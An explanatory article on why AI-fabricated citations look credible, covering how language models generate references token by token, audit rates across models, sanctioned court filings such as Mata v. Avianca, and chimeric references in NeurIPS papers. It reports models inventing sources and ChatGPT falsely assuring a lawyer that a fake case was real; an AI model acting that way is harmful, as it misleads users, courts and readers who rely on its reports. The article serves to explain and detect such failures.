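# Why AI-fabricated citations look credible

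## What is a fabricated citation, and how does a language model produce one?

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist. Writers have always made mistakes in their references, and a few have invented sources, but invented references became a regular problem only after late 2022, when ChatGPT and other chatbots came into wide use. These chatbots run on large language models, which generate text by predicting how it will continue. When a user asks for a court ruling or a journal article that supports some point, a model may answer with a title, names, a year and page numbers that look normal but match no publication. Researchers call this hallucination, their general term for plausible model output that has no basis in fact. Lawyers have submitted such references to courts, and scholars have included them in peer-reviewed papers.

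A citation lets readers check a claim by naming a source precisely enough for them to find and read. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes citation as a trust mechanism, in which readers assume that the source exists and supports the claim, and rarely verify either.

### The parts of a citation

An American case citation gives the location of a ruling in a set of printed volumes. A typical example, from Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, is Vela v. City of Houston, 276 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001). "F.3d" stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter, which collects the rulings of the federal courts of appeals. The ruling begins on page 659 of volume 276. A lawyer who relies on a particular passage adds a second page number, called a pincite, to show where it appears.

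A journal reference has most of the same parts. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* article by four authors, with the year, volume and pages run together as "2024;630:625–30". The table shows the parts of this reference beside those of the Vela citation.

| Part | Court case | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
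| Names | Vela v. City of Houston (the parties) | Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn, Gal (the authors) |
| Title | none; the parties' names serve as one | Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy |
| Publication | F.3d (the reporter) | Nature (the venue) |
| Volume | 276 | 630 |
| Page | 659 | 625–30 |
| Court | 5th Cir. (Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit) | none |
| Year | 2001 | 2024 |
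| Identifier | none | often a DOI |

A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for one publication. Typing the code into a resolver leads to that publication.

Much of this is redundant. Volume, reporter and page are enough to find Vela, and the names usually are too. The redundancy helps reveal errors because the parts have to agree with one another. One brief, filed before AI drafting was common, placed Vela in volume 216, which was wrong by a single digit. The lawyers missed the error, but Liu and colleagues found it years later by running an AI checking tool on old filings.

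### How a model fills in the parts

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, a syllable or a few digits. In training, its developer runs an enormous body of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that comes next. In use, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates citations the same way it generates any other phrase, without checking a law reporter or library catalogue unless the developer has connected a search tool.

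Suppose a user wants a federal appeals ruling on a Texas freight company's liability for a badly loaded trailer. (The case, the names and the percentages that follow are the author's own inventions.)

1. The model starts with a surname. Thousands would fit and none stands out. The draw falls on "Ostrander".
2. "v." follows with near certainty, and then a defendant that suits the question: "Pelican Freight Lines, Inc." and a comma.
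3. A volume number comes next. Several hundred are possible, each with a small probability, and the draw gives 412.
4. "F.3d" is almost certain, because the user asked for a modern appeals ruling.
5. The page could be nearly any number up to a thousand or so. The draw gives 887.
6. "(5th Cir." is likely, since Texas lies in the Fifth Circuit, and "2005)" fits, since volumes in the low 400s came out around then.

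A language model can fabricate a citation such as Ostrander v. Pelican Freight Lines, Inc., 412 F.3d 887 (5th Cir. 2005) by generating one token after another, each a reasonable continuation of the text before it. A reader who opened volume 412 at page 887 would find a different ruling.

For a famous case, the same loop gives the right answer. "347 U.S. 483" follows Brown v. Board of Education in so many documents that each number slot has one strong candidate. The model is more likely to get the numbers wrong for the thousands of sources that appear in the training text only a few times. Their format is familiar because all citations share it, but their particular numbers are rare. For example, if a citation has ten tokens of fixed format and the model gets each right 99% of the time, all ten will be right, and the citation will look correct, about 90% of the time. If the model then has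 a 30% chance of getting the volume right and a 10% chance of getting the page right, both will be right only 3% of the time.

Several measurements fit this account. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The page numbers were right for 93% of highly cited papers but only 41% of papers from 2025 and 2026, although all three models could search the web. Accuracy fell far less for author names, perhaps because search results display them. In tests by Topaz and colleagues, when a model identified a real paper, it gave the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96%, but the right author list only 52%. Typically the first author was real and the model had made up the rest.

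Invented details also change from one attempt to the next, as expected when a model samples from a flat distribution. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that models often named different authors for the same invented title in separate sessions, but consistent authors for real titles. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave a model each request three times. Of the references that appeared only once, 29% matched a real publication, compared with 89% of those that appeared at least twice.

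None of this is direct evidence of the mechanism. Fabrication is also not inevitable, because developers can train a model to refuse. When Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the requests with the explanation that it could not supply reliable details, but 24 of the models rarely or never declined.

### Three kinds of bad citation and two kinds of check

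Some fabricated citations are entirely invented. Others, called chimeric references, combine real elements, such as an author and a journal, with a title that nobody ever published. A misattributed citation, by contrast, refers to a real source that does not contain the claim or quotation the writer attributes to it.

Different checks catch these faults. An existence check confirms that the source exists and that its main details match the reference. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for automated checkers, uses the same definition. A support check means reading the source to confirm that it supports the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that passes the first check and fails the second. A model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of test questions, with every detail of the reference correct, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge".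 The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

Checking that a cited case exists takes much less work than checking what it says. Liu and colleagues sort the errors that courts have discussed into five types. A database lookup finds two of them, cases that do not exist and case names that do not match the volume and page. Finding the other three (wrong page references, or pincites, altered quotations, and rulings that do not support the stated proposition) requires the text of the opinion. The researchers planted errors of all five types in excerpts from real briefs and asked OpenAI's GPT-5, with access to legal databases and the web, to find them. It caught every non-existent case, 97% of the mismatched names, 84% of the misrepresented rulings and 83% of the altered quotations, but only 18% of the wrong pincites. The researchers attribute the low pincite figure to free databases,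 which often omit the official page numbers.

Some references fall between the categories. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, a model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular paper with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The citation is not a fabrication, because the cardiovascular paper exists, but it fails the existence check, and a reader who followed the identifier would find the orthodontics paper instead.

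### How often models fabricate references

Published fabrication rates range from a few per cent to almost 100%, largely because the audits set different tasks and count failure differently. The audit by Topaz and colleagues covers the newest models, released up to May 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55% gave a title that matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but only because it refused so often; 21% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, had the highest rate, 98%. Fifty of the passages came from papers that already had a fabricated reference in the same place, so the task may have been harder than an ordinary request.

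Naser asked ten commercial models for references in four academic fields and obtained rates from 11% (GPT-5-mini) to 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5). His method deserves a closer look, because much of the spread between audits comes from choices of this sort. He scored each of 69,557 references against three databases as

score = 100 × (0.6 T + 0.2 A + 0.2 Y),

where T is the share of words that the title has in common with the nearest real title, A the overlap in authors and Y the agreement in year. A score of 80 or more counted as real. A reference with the right author and year and half the title's words scores 70 and so counts as a hallucination. When Naser lowered the bar to 65, the range narrowed to between 9% and 24%, and the rate across all ten models fell from about 42% to about 17%. The lower figure is probably nearer the truth for fabrication proper: he had another model look up 75 references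 that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them to be real. Only 6% of his original failures bore no resemblance to any publication. Distorted memories of real papers were far more common.

He also found that the models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for references. When he did ask for references, every model did worse with "recent" ones than with "seminal" ones. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in computer science. They collected about 330,000 references from 13 models, mostly from 2025, and the share of invalid references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. The overall share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across the models.

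Web search reduces the problem unevenly. Xu and colleagues found that turning it on had no consistent effect. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, where the models had search and already knew which paper to look for, outright fabrication fell to 1.8% of individual fields, but only 51% of the references were correct in every field. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead links with no copy in the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of the web. These pages had probably never existed, although the archive does miss some real pages. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%. Fan and colleagues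 counted claims instead of references and treated a claim as hallucinated if either its source or its content failed. By that stricter measure, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it.

Legal prompts produce lower rates, at least for ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of its free version on about 100 legal drafting requests and found that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.6% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than earlier GPT-4o models.

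The oldest figures are now only of historical interest. According to Naser, William Walters and Esther Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Progress since then has been uneven. In Naser's own audit, which kept the task the same, the rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5.

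### How many reach the courts

The best-known count of fabricated material in litigation comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains. It includes a decision when the court found or implied that a party had relied on material that an AI system made up. Most entries concern fake citations, but other invented content counts too. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and about 1,600 in June, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves.

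The pace may be slowing. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and he does not regard the total as large. The total is certainly incomplete. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by American law professors, lists the likely gaps: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all those they notice, and most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions rarely reach the searchable databases.

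Fabricated citations that go unnoticed have passed at least one reviewer, meaning anyone whose job is to read a document before others rely on it, such as a partner, judge, opposing lawyer, peer reviewer or editor. Some reviewers never look at the references. Those who do might see nothing wrong for several psychological reasons. One is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, which can affect how they judge it. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A third is truth-default, the tendency to believe what one is told unless something prompts suspicion, and a perfectly formatted citation gives little reason for it.

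## How do invented court cases survive a skim?

In March 2023 Peter LoDuca, a New York lawyer, signed a court filing whose lead authority was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). No court issued that decision. His colleague Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had obtained it from ChatGPT. LoDuca read the filing before signing, but only for "flow" and large grammatical errors, and found nothing wrong. Judge Castel later described the faults in the invented decision in his sanctions opinion, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). LoDuca could have seen some of them on the page, but he would have had to look something up to find the others.

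### The Varghese decision

Roberto Mata sued Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, which gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers needed rulings in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the two-year period.

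Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, then asked for supporting case law, then for "specific holdings in federal cases", then for more cases. Each request produced new ones. According to the court's order of May 2023, which Justia hosts, the filing opened its argument with Varghese.

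The Varghese citation is correct in form. Volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series has a page 1339 and contains decisions from 2019, and the Eleventh Circuit is a real appeals court. But a reader who turned to that page would have found J.D. v. Azar, a D.C. Circuit ruling that begins on page 1291.

Avianca's lawyers told the court within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several either, so he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April LoDuca filed the text Schwartz had been able to get from ChatGPT, which added more official-looking details. The Varghese case now had a docket number (the number a court gives to each lawsuit) and a panel of three real judges. The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic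 filing began in 2010. Two of the three judges sit on that court, but the third, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth Circuit. This mismatch is weaker evidence of fabrication than it seems, because federal appeals judges sometimes sit with other circuits as visitors.

The text also contradicted itself. It began as a claim by Susan Varghese over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then became a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but the filing later became a Chapter 13 bankruptcy without explanation. (Chapter 7 liquidates a debtor's assets, while Chapter 13 sets up a repayment plan.) The airline had also gone bankrupt, in China. Arbitration came up abruptly in the middle, many quotation marks were unpaired, and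 the text stopped without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", though he granted that the invented decisions had some traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions".

Anyone who read the text of the invented opinion could have noticed that the plaintiff and the bankruptcy changed and that the ending was missing. Checking the volume, the docket number and the party's name required a look-up, and checking the judge's circuit required either a look-up or some knowledge of the judges. But the March filing contained only citations and quotations, so its readers could not see the contradictions. Its one visible weakness was the legal point, which took expertise to recognize. Avianca's lawyers noted that Mata had cited no existing authority for the idea that bankruptcy extends the two-year limit.

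LoDuca had the text in front of him when he signed the April affidavit, but he testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were false. Castel thought that reading just the opening passages of Varghese would have shown him that they were.

Two other decisions in the same bundle had errors that readers would need outside knowledge to notice. Miller v. United Airlines applied the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on international flights, to the real 1991 crash of a plane flying from Denver to Colorado Springs. It also dated United's bankruptcy to 1992, ten years too early, and gave the airline a defence lawyer called Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a later Attorney General. Petersen v. Iran Air confused the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cited itself as precedent.

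### What is really at the cited pages

Varghese cited six more decisions that do not exist, or do not exist as cited. Castel looked up all six, as well as Varghese, Miller and Petersen. The table lists the nine invented citations and what he found for each.

| Invented citation | What is at that volume and page | Court matches | Year matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | J.D. v. Azar (D.C. Cir. 2019) | no | yes |
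| Miller v. United Airlines, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | Greenleaf v. Garlock (3d Cir. 1999) | no | yes |
| Petersen v. Iran Air, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | United States v. ISS Marine Services (D.D.C. 2012) | yes | yes |
| Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | Gibbs v. Maxwell House (11th Cir. 1984) | yes | yes |
| Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | United States v. Clerkley (4th Cir. 1977) | no | yes |
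| Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | two brief orders (11th Cir.) | yes | no date given |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | Witt v. Metropolitan Life (11th Cir. 2014) | yes | yes |
| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States (11th Cir. 2008) | yes | yes |
| In re BDC 56 LLC, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | In re 652 West 160th LLC (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) | no | yes |

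The year is right for the volume in all eight citations where Castel dated the real decision, and the court is right in five of the nine citations. The Holliday and Petersen citations also have the right first page, so their volume, page, court and year all match a real decision and only the parties' names are false. Thirteen federal appeals courts share the Federal Reporter, so chance would not usually produce four matching courts in seven appeals citations. Perhaps the model had memorized some of these citations from its training text and attached new names to them, but nine citations are too few to settle that.

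Two of the case names are also real. The Supreme Court decided Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines in 1996 (516 U.S. 217), and In re BDC 56 LLC is at 330 F.3d 111. Both invented versions keep the real volume number but change the reporter, which makes them chimeric references. Neither real case discusses the bankruptcy stay, the point Varghese cited them for.

Comparing the parts of a citation can expose an error, but it is little help here because the parts mostly agree. A careful reader who compared the year with the volume number in all eight citations, without opening any source, would have found no conflict.

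### What each element suggests, and what it costs to test

Schwartz told the court that he believed the cases were real because they had features such as "case captions, the names of the judges from the correct locations" and detailed facts. Castel doubted much of Schwartz's account, partly because Schwartz had searched for Varghese, failed to find it and not disclosed this. The list is therefore weak evidence of what misled Schwartz, though it fairly describes what a lawyer sees in such cases.

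| Element | What a lawyer takes from it | How to test it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names | the kind of dispute | search for the name | free, but a different case may have the same name |
| Reporter, volume and page | a published ruling that anyone can find | enter them on a free case-law site | about a minute |
| Court and year | whether the ruling binds the judge, and how current it is | compare them with the volume and the law at issue | nothing, for a reader who knows the field |
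| Docket number | a lawsuit with a file | look it up in the court's records | an account and a small fee |
| Westlaw or Lexis number | a ruling in a commercial database | enter it in that database | a subscription or a visit to a law library |
| Judge's name or initials | a particular person decided the case | check the court's list of judges | free, but exposes only judges on the wrong court |
| Summary | the ruling helps the argument | read the ruling | the most time |

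Looking up the volume and page is the most efficient check, because a false citation to a printed reporter nearly always leads to some other case. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and see the decision. He also claimed he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe him, noting that Schwartz had 30 years of litigation experience.

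A search for an invented case can turn up a real one with the same name. Every invented decision that the lawyers filed in *Mata* paired a plausible surname with an airline, as real passenger suits do, and one of the names, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, also belongs to a real case. A hurried checker who searches for that name will find the real case and may stop there.

An expert can check a case's court and year with no effort and its judges' names with little more, but these checks expose only careless fakes. Using real judges' names also does harm, because it attributes to living judges opinions they never wrote. Castel ordered the lawyers to send a letter to each judge named in the fake opinions.

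The summary is probably the most persuasive part of an invented case, because lawyers are looking for relevant rulings. It is also the weakest evidence that the case is real. Schwartz asked for rulings in which bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and the model wrote descriptions to match. Any request that specifies the holding will tend to produce a case with that holding, whether or not one exists.

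Asking the model whether a case is real is another easy test, but it is almost worthless. When Schwartz asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT answered yes and added that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Proving that a case does not exist can take longer than finding one that does. Law librarians are used to citations with transposed years and misspelt parties, and they can usually work out the intended case. Counsel's *Hallucinated case citations* describes a librarian who tried every available tool on a citation that seemed legitimate at first glance before suspecting it was invented. Search results have also become harder to interpret because genuine rulings now mention invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that legal research platforms now put clear warnings in front of rulings that cite hallucinated authority.

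Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of such cases, explained why the fakes pass in an interview with the news agency AFP, published by The Straits Times. Legal citations always have the same format, he said, so a model can easily follow the template, and no lawyer knows all past cases. He argues that a lawyer can therefore tell whether a citation is real only by checking it. The nine citations in the table support his point about format, as they fit the template down to the year. His point about lawyers' knowledge holds best for minor rulings. A specialist in air travel law might well have wondered why a federal appeals decision on exactly this question was unfamiliar, but nobody expects to recognise an unpublished order from a trial court. His conclusion is right for a citation on its own but slightly too strong for longer text, since the first few passages of Varghese were enough to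 show it was fake.

### Invented cases among genuine ones

*Mata* was extreme in that, apart from the invented cases, the filing cited few real authorities, and almost none of them supported it. The next case had far more genuine citations around the false ones.

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer for a company that a toy maker had sued for trademark infringement, filed a brief asking a New York federal court to dismiss the claims. Judge Failla found in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that AI had invented some of the cases in the brief. When she said that a quarter of the cited cases did not exist, Feldman corrected her: "Fourteen out of 60 cited cases." The other 46 were real, but Joel MacMull, a co-defendant's lawyer, counted eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

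This mixture defeats a reader who samples. Suppose someone picks citations at random and looks up each one. The first is real with probability 46/60. If it is, the second is real with probability 45/59, and so on, so the chance that *k* checks find no invented case is

(46/60) × (45/59) × … × ((46 − *k* + 1)/(60 − *k* + 1)).

That comes to 44% for three checks, 25% for five, and 5% for ten. Each real case a reader finds may also make the rest seem safer and lead the reader to stop checking sooner.

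By his own account, Feldman ran the brief through three rounds of AI review, which included the research tool vLex and a citation checker called Paxton AI, and never checked any of the citations himself. He suggested that the checkers had introduced the false cases. Failla did not believe this and concluded that AI had generated the cases and that Feldman had failed to verify them.

MacMull emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days after the brief was filed. He suspected AI partly because the brief began with a three-page "Introduction" and then had a "Preliminary Statement" that largely repeated it. The prose around the citations also made Failla suspicious of Feldman's later filings. One had a long flourish about the scribes of Ashurbanipal, and the next, three days later, opened with a nine-line run-on sentence.

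In August, with a hearing on his first brief already scheduled, Feldman submitted another that cited Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC as a 2018 D.C. Circuit ruling at 908 F.3d 49, affirming a lower court's 2012 decision at 44 F. Supp. 3d 1. Neither decision exists. The first citation leads to a page in a 2018 Fourth Circuit criminal appeal, and the second leads to a 2014 ruling about dog breeders and the federal definition of retail pet stores. Feldman defended the Himmelstein citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search, which listed a real Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC with a different volume, page and year. That case concerned credit reporting.

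A reader could have caught this invented case without a search. The brief was discussing a New York consumer protection statute, and Failla wrote that citing a federal case from the District of Columbia on that subject should give any reasonable lawyer pause. Feldman meant to cite Himmelstein, McConnell, Gribben, Donoghue & Joseph, LLP v. Matthew Bender & Co., a 2021 decision of New York's highest court that he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

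Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, so the company lost without a ruling on its arguments. In October 2026 she also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 in fees and costs, reasoning that courts depend on lawyers to point out the other side's false citations (The National Law Review, 2026).

An Arizona disability case involved a smaller mix of real and invented citations, and the other side did not notice. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona included a table of 19 citations to 15 different cases. Three of the 15 cases do not exist. Most of the remaining citations are well-formed and refer to real rulings, but some include wrong quotations or unsupported claims. The judge counted only five to seven of the 19 entries as sound.

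A contract lawyer wrote the brief after confirming that she had received a court bulletin about invented cases. A supervising lawyer, whose job included spot-checking citations, called the arguments "great". If she had looked up three of the 15 cases at random, she would have missed all three invented ones 48% of the time. The firm's owner then reviewed and signed the brief. The government's lawyers, opposing the brief, criticised one citation, a real case that relied on superseded regulations, but did not mention the invented cases. The judge found those herself.

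### Have the fakes become harder to spot since 2023?

The three invented cases in the Arizona brief are more convincing than Varghese. One of them, a suit by a claimant named Hobbs, is dated July 2021 and has the Westlaw number 2021 WL 3082823 and the docket number CV-20-00613-PHX-MTL. "PHX" stands for Phoenix and "MTL" for Judge Michael T. Liburdi. The other two docket numbers end in the initials of John Z. Boyle and Douglas L. Rayes. All three are real federal judges in Arizona, according to PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI generated false citations*. Cronkite News (2025) reports that the court ordered the lawyer to write to each of them.

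The defendants' names also fit the dates. People who challenge a disability decision sue the head of the Social Security Administration, so the defendant's name changes with the officeholder. The invented case from 2016 names Colvin and the one from 2018 names Berryhill. The real cases in the same brief name Colvin in 2014 and 2015 and Berryhill in 2017.

The judge wrote that these citations had "all the markings of a hallucinated case": a name that appears real, an actual court, an actual judge's initials and a date. Genuine citations have the same features, so the list does not help a reader tell a fake citation from a real one.

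*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, lists five more false citations, from two motions by lawyers for the state's former prisons commissioner. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had taken them from ChatGPT and added them to drafts by a colleague, William Cranford. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors and filed the motions. Like LoDuca, who read for flow, he was looking for the errors that a language model is least likely to make.

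- United States v. Baker, 539 F. App'x 937 (11th Cir. 2013). A real Baker from the same court and year is at 529 F. App'x 987, with one digit different in each number. It is an appeal about a criminal sentence. The cited address belongs to another Eleventh Circuit ruling from 2013, which does not discuss the point either.
- Kelley v. City of Birmingham, 2021 WL 1118031. The only case of that name that the court could find is a 1939 ruling on a traffic offence.
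- Greer v. Warden, FCC Coleman I, 2020 WL 3060362. The court found no such case.
- Wilson v. Jackson, 2006 WL 8438651. The Westlaw number leads to an injury suit against a barge company, also from 2006.
- Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co., No. 3:05-cv-479, 2006 WL 3343787. The parties and the docket number are real, but the court found no ruling with that name that makes the cited point.

Most of the invented cases came with a short summary that matched the argument exactly, such as a court refusing to let unrelated disputes delay a deposition. The legal points were also routine. Both sides agreed that the prisoner would give a deposition and disagreed only about when, so a reviewer had little reason to question the cases. The prisoner's lawyers still looked them up and reported the fabrications eight days after the first motion.

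The same features recur in invented cases from 2023 to 2025: a correct format, a real court, a name suited to the dispute, a date that fits the other details, and a tailored summary. But the citations became harder to check. Of the six decisions that Schwartz and his colleagues admitted were inventions, two had Westlaw numbers as their main citation. In the Alabama and Arizona orders, seven of eight did. A reader can disprove a citation to a printed volume in a minute on a free website, but the site may lack unpublished rulings, so failing to find one there proves little. After dropping his subscription, Feldman told MacMull that he couldn't verify Westlaw-only citations, although he later admitted that he could have used Westlaw at a bar association library.

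This difference may come from the subject matter. Disputes over depositions and disability claims produce many unpublished trial court rulings, and a model asked about them will imitate the rulings in its training data. The comparison also favours the later fakes because Castel made the lawyers in *Mata* hand over the text of their cases, and the text of Varghese was unconvincing. In the 2025 cases nobody produced an opinion to read. Judged on the citations alone, Varghese compares well with the Alabama five, and Feldman's Himmelstein, also from 2025, is cruder than either.

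Sanctions orders are also limited as evidence because they list only the fakes that somebody caught. If invented citations had become much more convincing, the best of them would be missing from the record. In these four cases, the later fakes mostly take more work to check, but they look no more genuine on the page.

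## How are invented scholarly references built from real parts?

Readers can recognise more in a journal reference than in a court citation, because a journal reference names the people who did the work. Specialists know who studies a subject, who writes with whom and where they publish, so an invented reference that gets those details right looks familiar to them as well as correctly formatted.

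In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) analyzed a reference that a model invented during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The article doesn't exist, but Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have written papers with Schleider. Some of the title's words appear in the titles of their real papers. The journal, the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, is also real, the volume fits the year and the pages fit the volume. The DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads to no publication.

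Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells citation-checking software, calls the chimeric references described earlier "Frankenstein" citations. The most detailed attempt to classify them covers 100 references from one AI conference.

### Ansari's five categories

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in AI research, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of them. The software flags references it cannot find online, and a person then checks each one. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues listed 100 references, from 53 papers, that the company's staff judged to be invented, with a short comment on each.

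In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references into five categories. Ansari gave each reference a primary code for its most noticeable fault and a secondary code for a further fault.

| Category | What is wrong | Primary code | Secondary code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | nothing matches any real work | 66 | 1 | an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
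| Partial attribute corruption | real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 | a real team of authors with an invented title |
| Identifier hijacking | a working identifier opens a different paper | 4 | 29 | an invented preprint with the number of a real one |
| Placeholder | the model left template text unfilled | 2 | 4 | "Firstname Lastname" as the author |
| Semantic hallucination | the title suits the field, but no such work exists | 1 | 63 | a paper on GPT-2 credited to "Nanda, N." |

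In their comments, GPTZero's staff linked 54 of the 100 references to something real, either a matching or very similar title, authors who have published together, or an identifier that opens another paper. The other 46 had no such link, so at least 20 of the 66 references that Ansari classed as total fabrications contain or resemble part of a real work. This casts doubt on Ansari's conclusion, drawn from the 66%, that language models usually invent references outright and seldom corrupt real ones.

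Even the count of 46 may be too high. One reference on the list, to a 2022 preprint called "Mineclip" by Mehdi Azabou and others, had the identifier of an unrelated paper. GPTZero found no match for its title or authors, and Ansari presents it as an invention. The authors who had cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant a real 2021 preprint by Azabou and colleagues, whose title begins "Mine your own view". The reference shared only the first author and one word of the title with that preprint. That would make it a distorted version of a real paper, like most of the failures in Naser's audit.

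Several references on the list combine details from two or three real papers. One has the title of DeepFM, a paper on predicting clicks, but the authors, year and conference of a paper by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Another takes most of its authors from one paper, its title from a second and its identifier from a third. The list also credits the economist Claudia Goldin with an article on the gender wage gap that she never wrote, at a volume and page where the *American Economic Review* printed something else.

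Famous names turn up in invented references more often than chance would predict. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the author names in references that probably do not exist. These names were 22% less likely to match a known researcher than the names in genuine references, so models often invent people too. The researchers whose names did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. A model that picks likely words would produce this pattern, because prominent names appear more often in its training text.

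### Two references taken apart

Ansari's main example of partial corruption is a reference that credits Mario Paolone and eight co-authors with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", in volume 35 of *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, 2020. The nine did publish a paper together that year, but according to GPTZero's staff, the reference gets the title, publisher, volume, issue and pages wrong. A reader who searches for the authors will find a real paper with the right names and date, and may not check the other details.

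A title search should be enough to expose this kind of fake. Ansari rates it as hard to detect because a checker has to compare every detail, which seems too pessimistic. A reference to MuSR, a reasoning test for language models, is harder to catch. Its title is real, but it omits two of the authors, adds someone who isn't one, and names the wrong conference and year. A title search finds the paper, so only comparing the details exposes the errors. This reference also does less damage, because the reader still reaches the right paper.

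Ansari also suggests that familiar names make reviewers less careful. The Paolone reference is a poor example of this, because it appeared in a paper on adaptive control at an AI conference, where the reviewers may never have heard of the nine power engineers.

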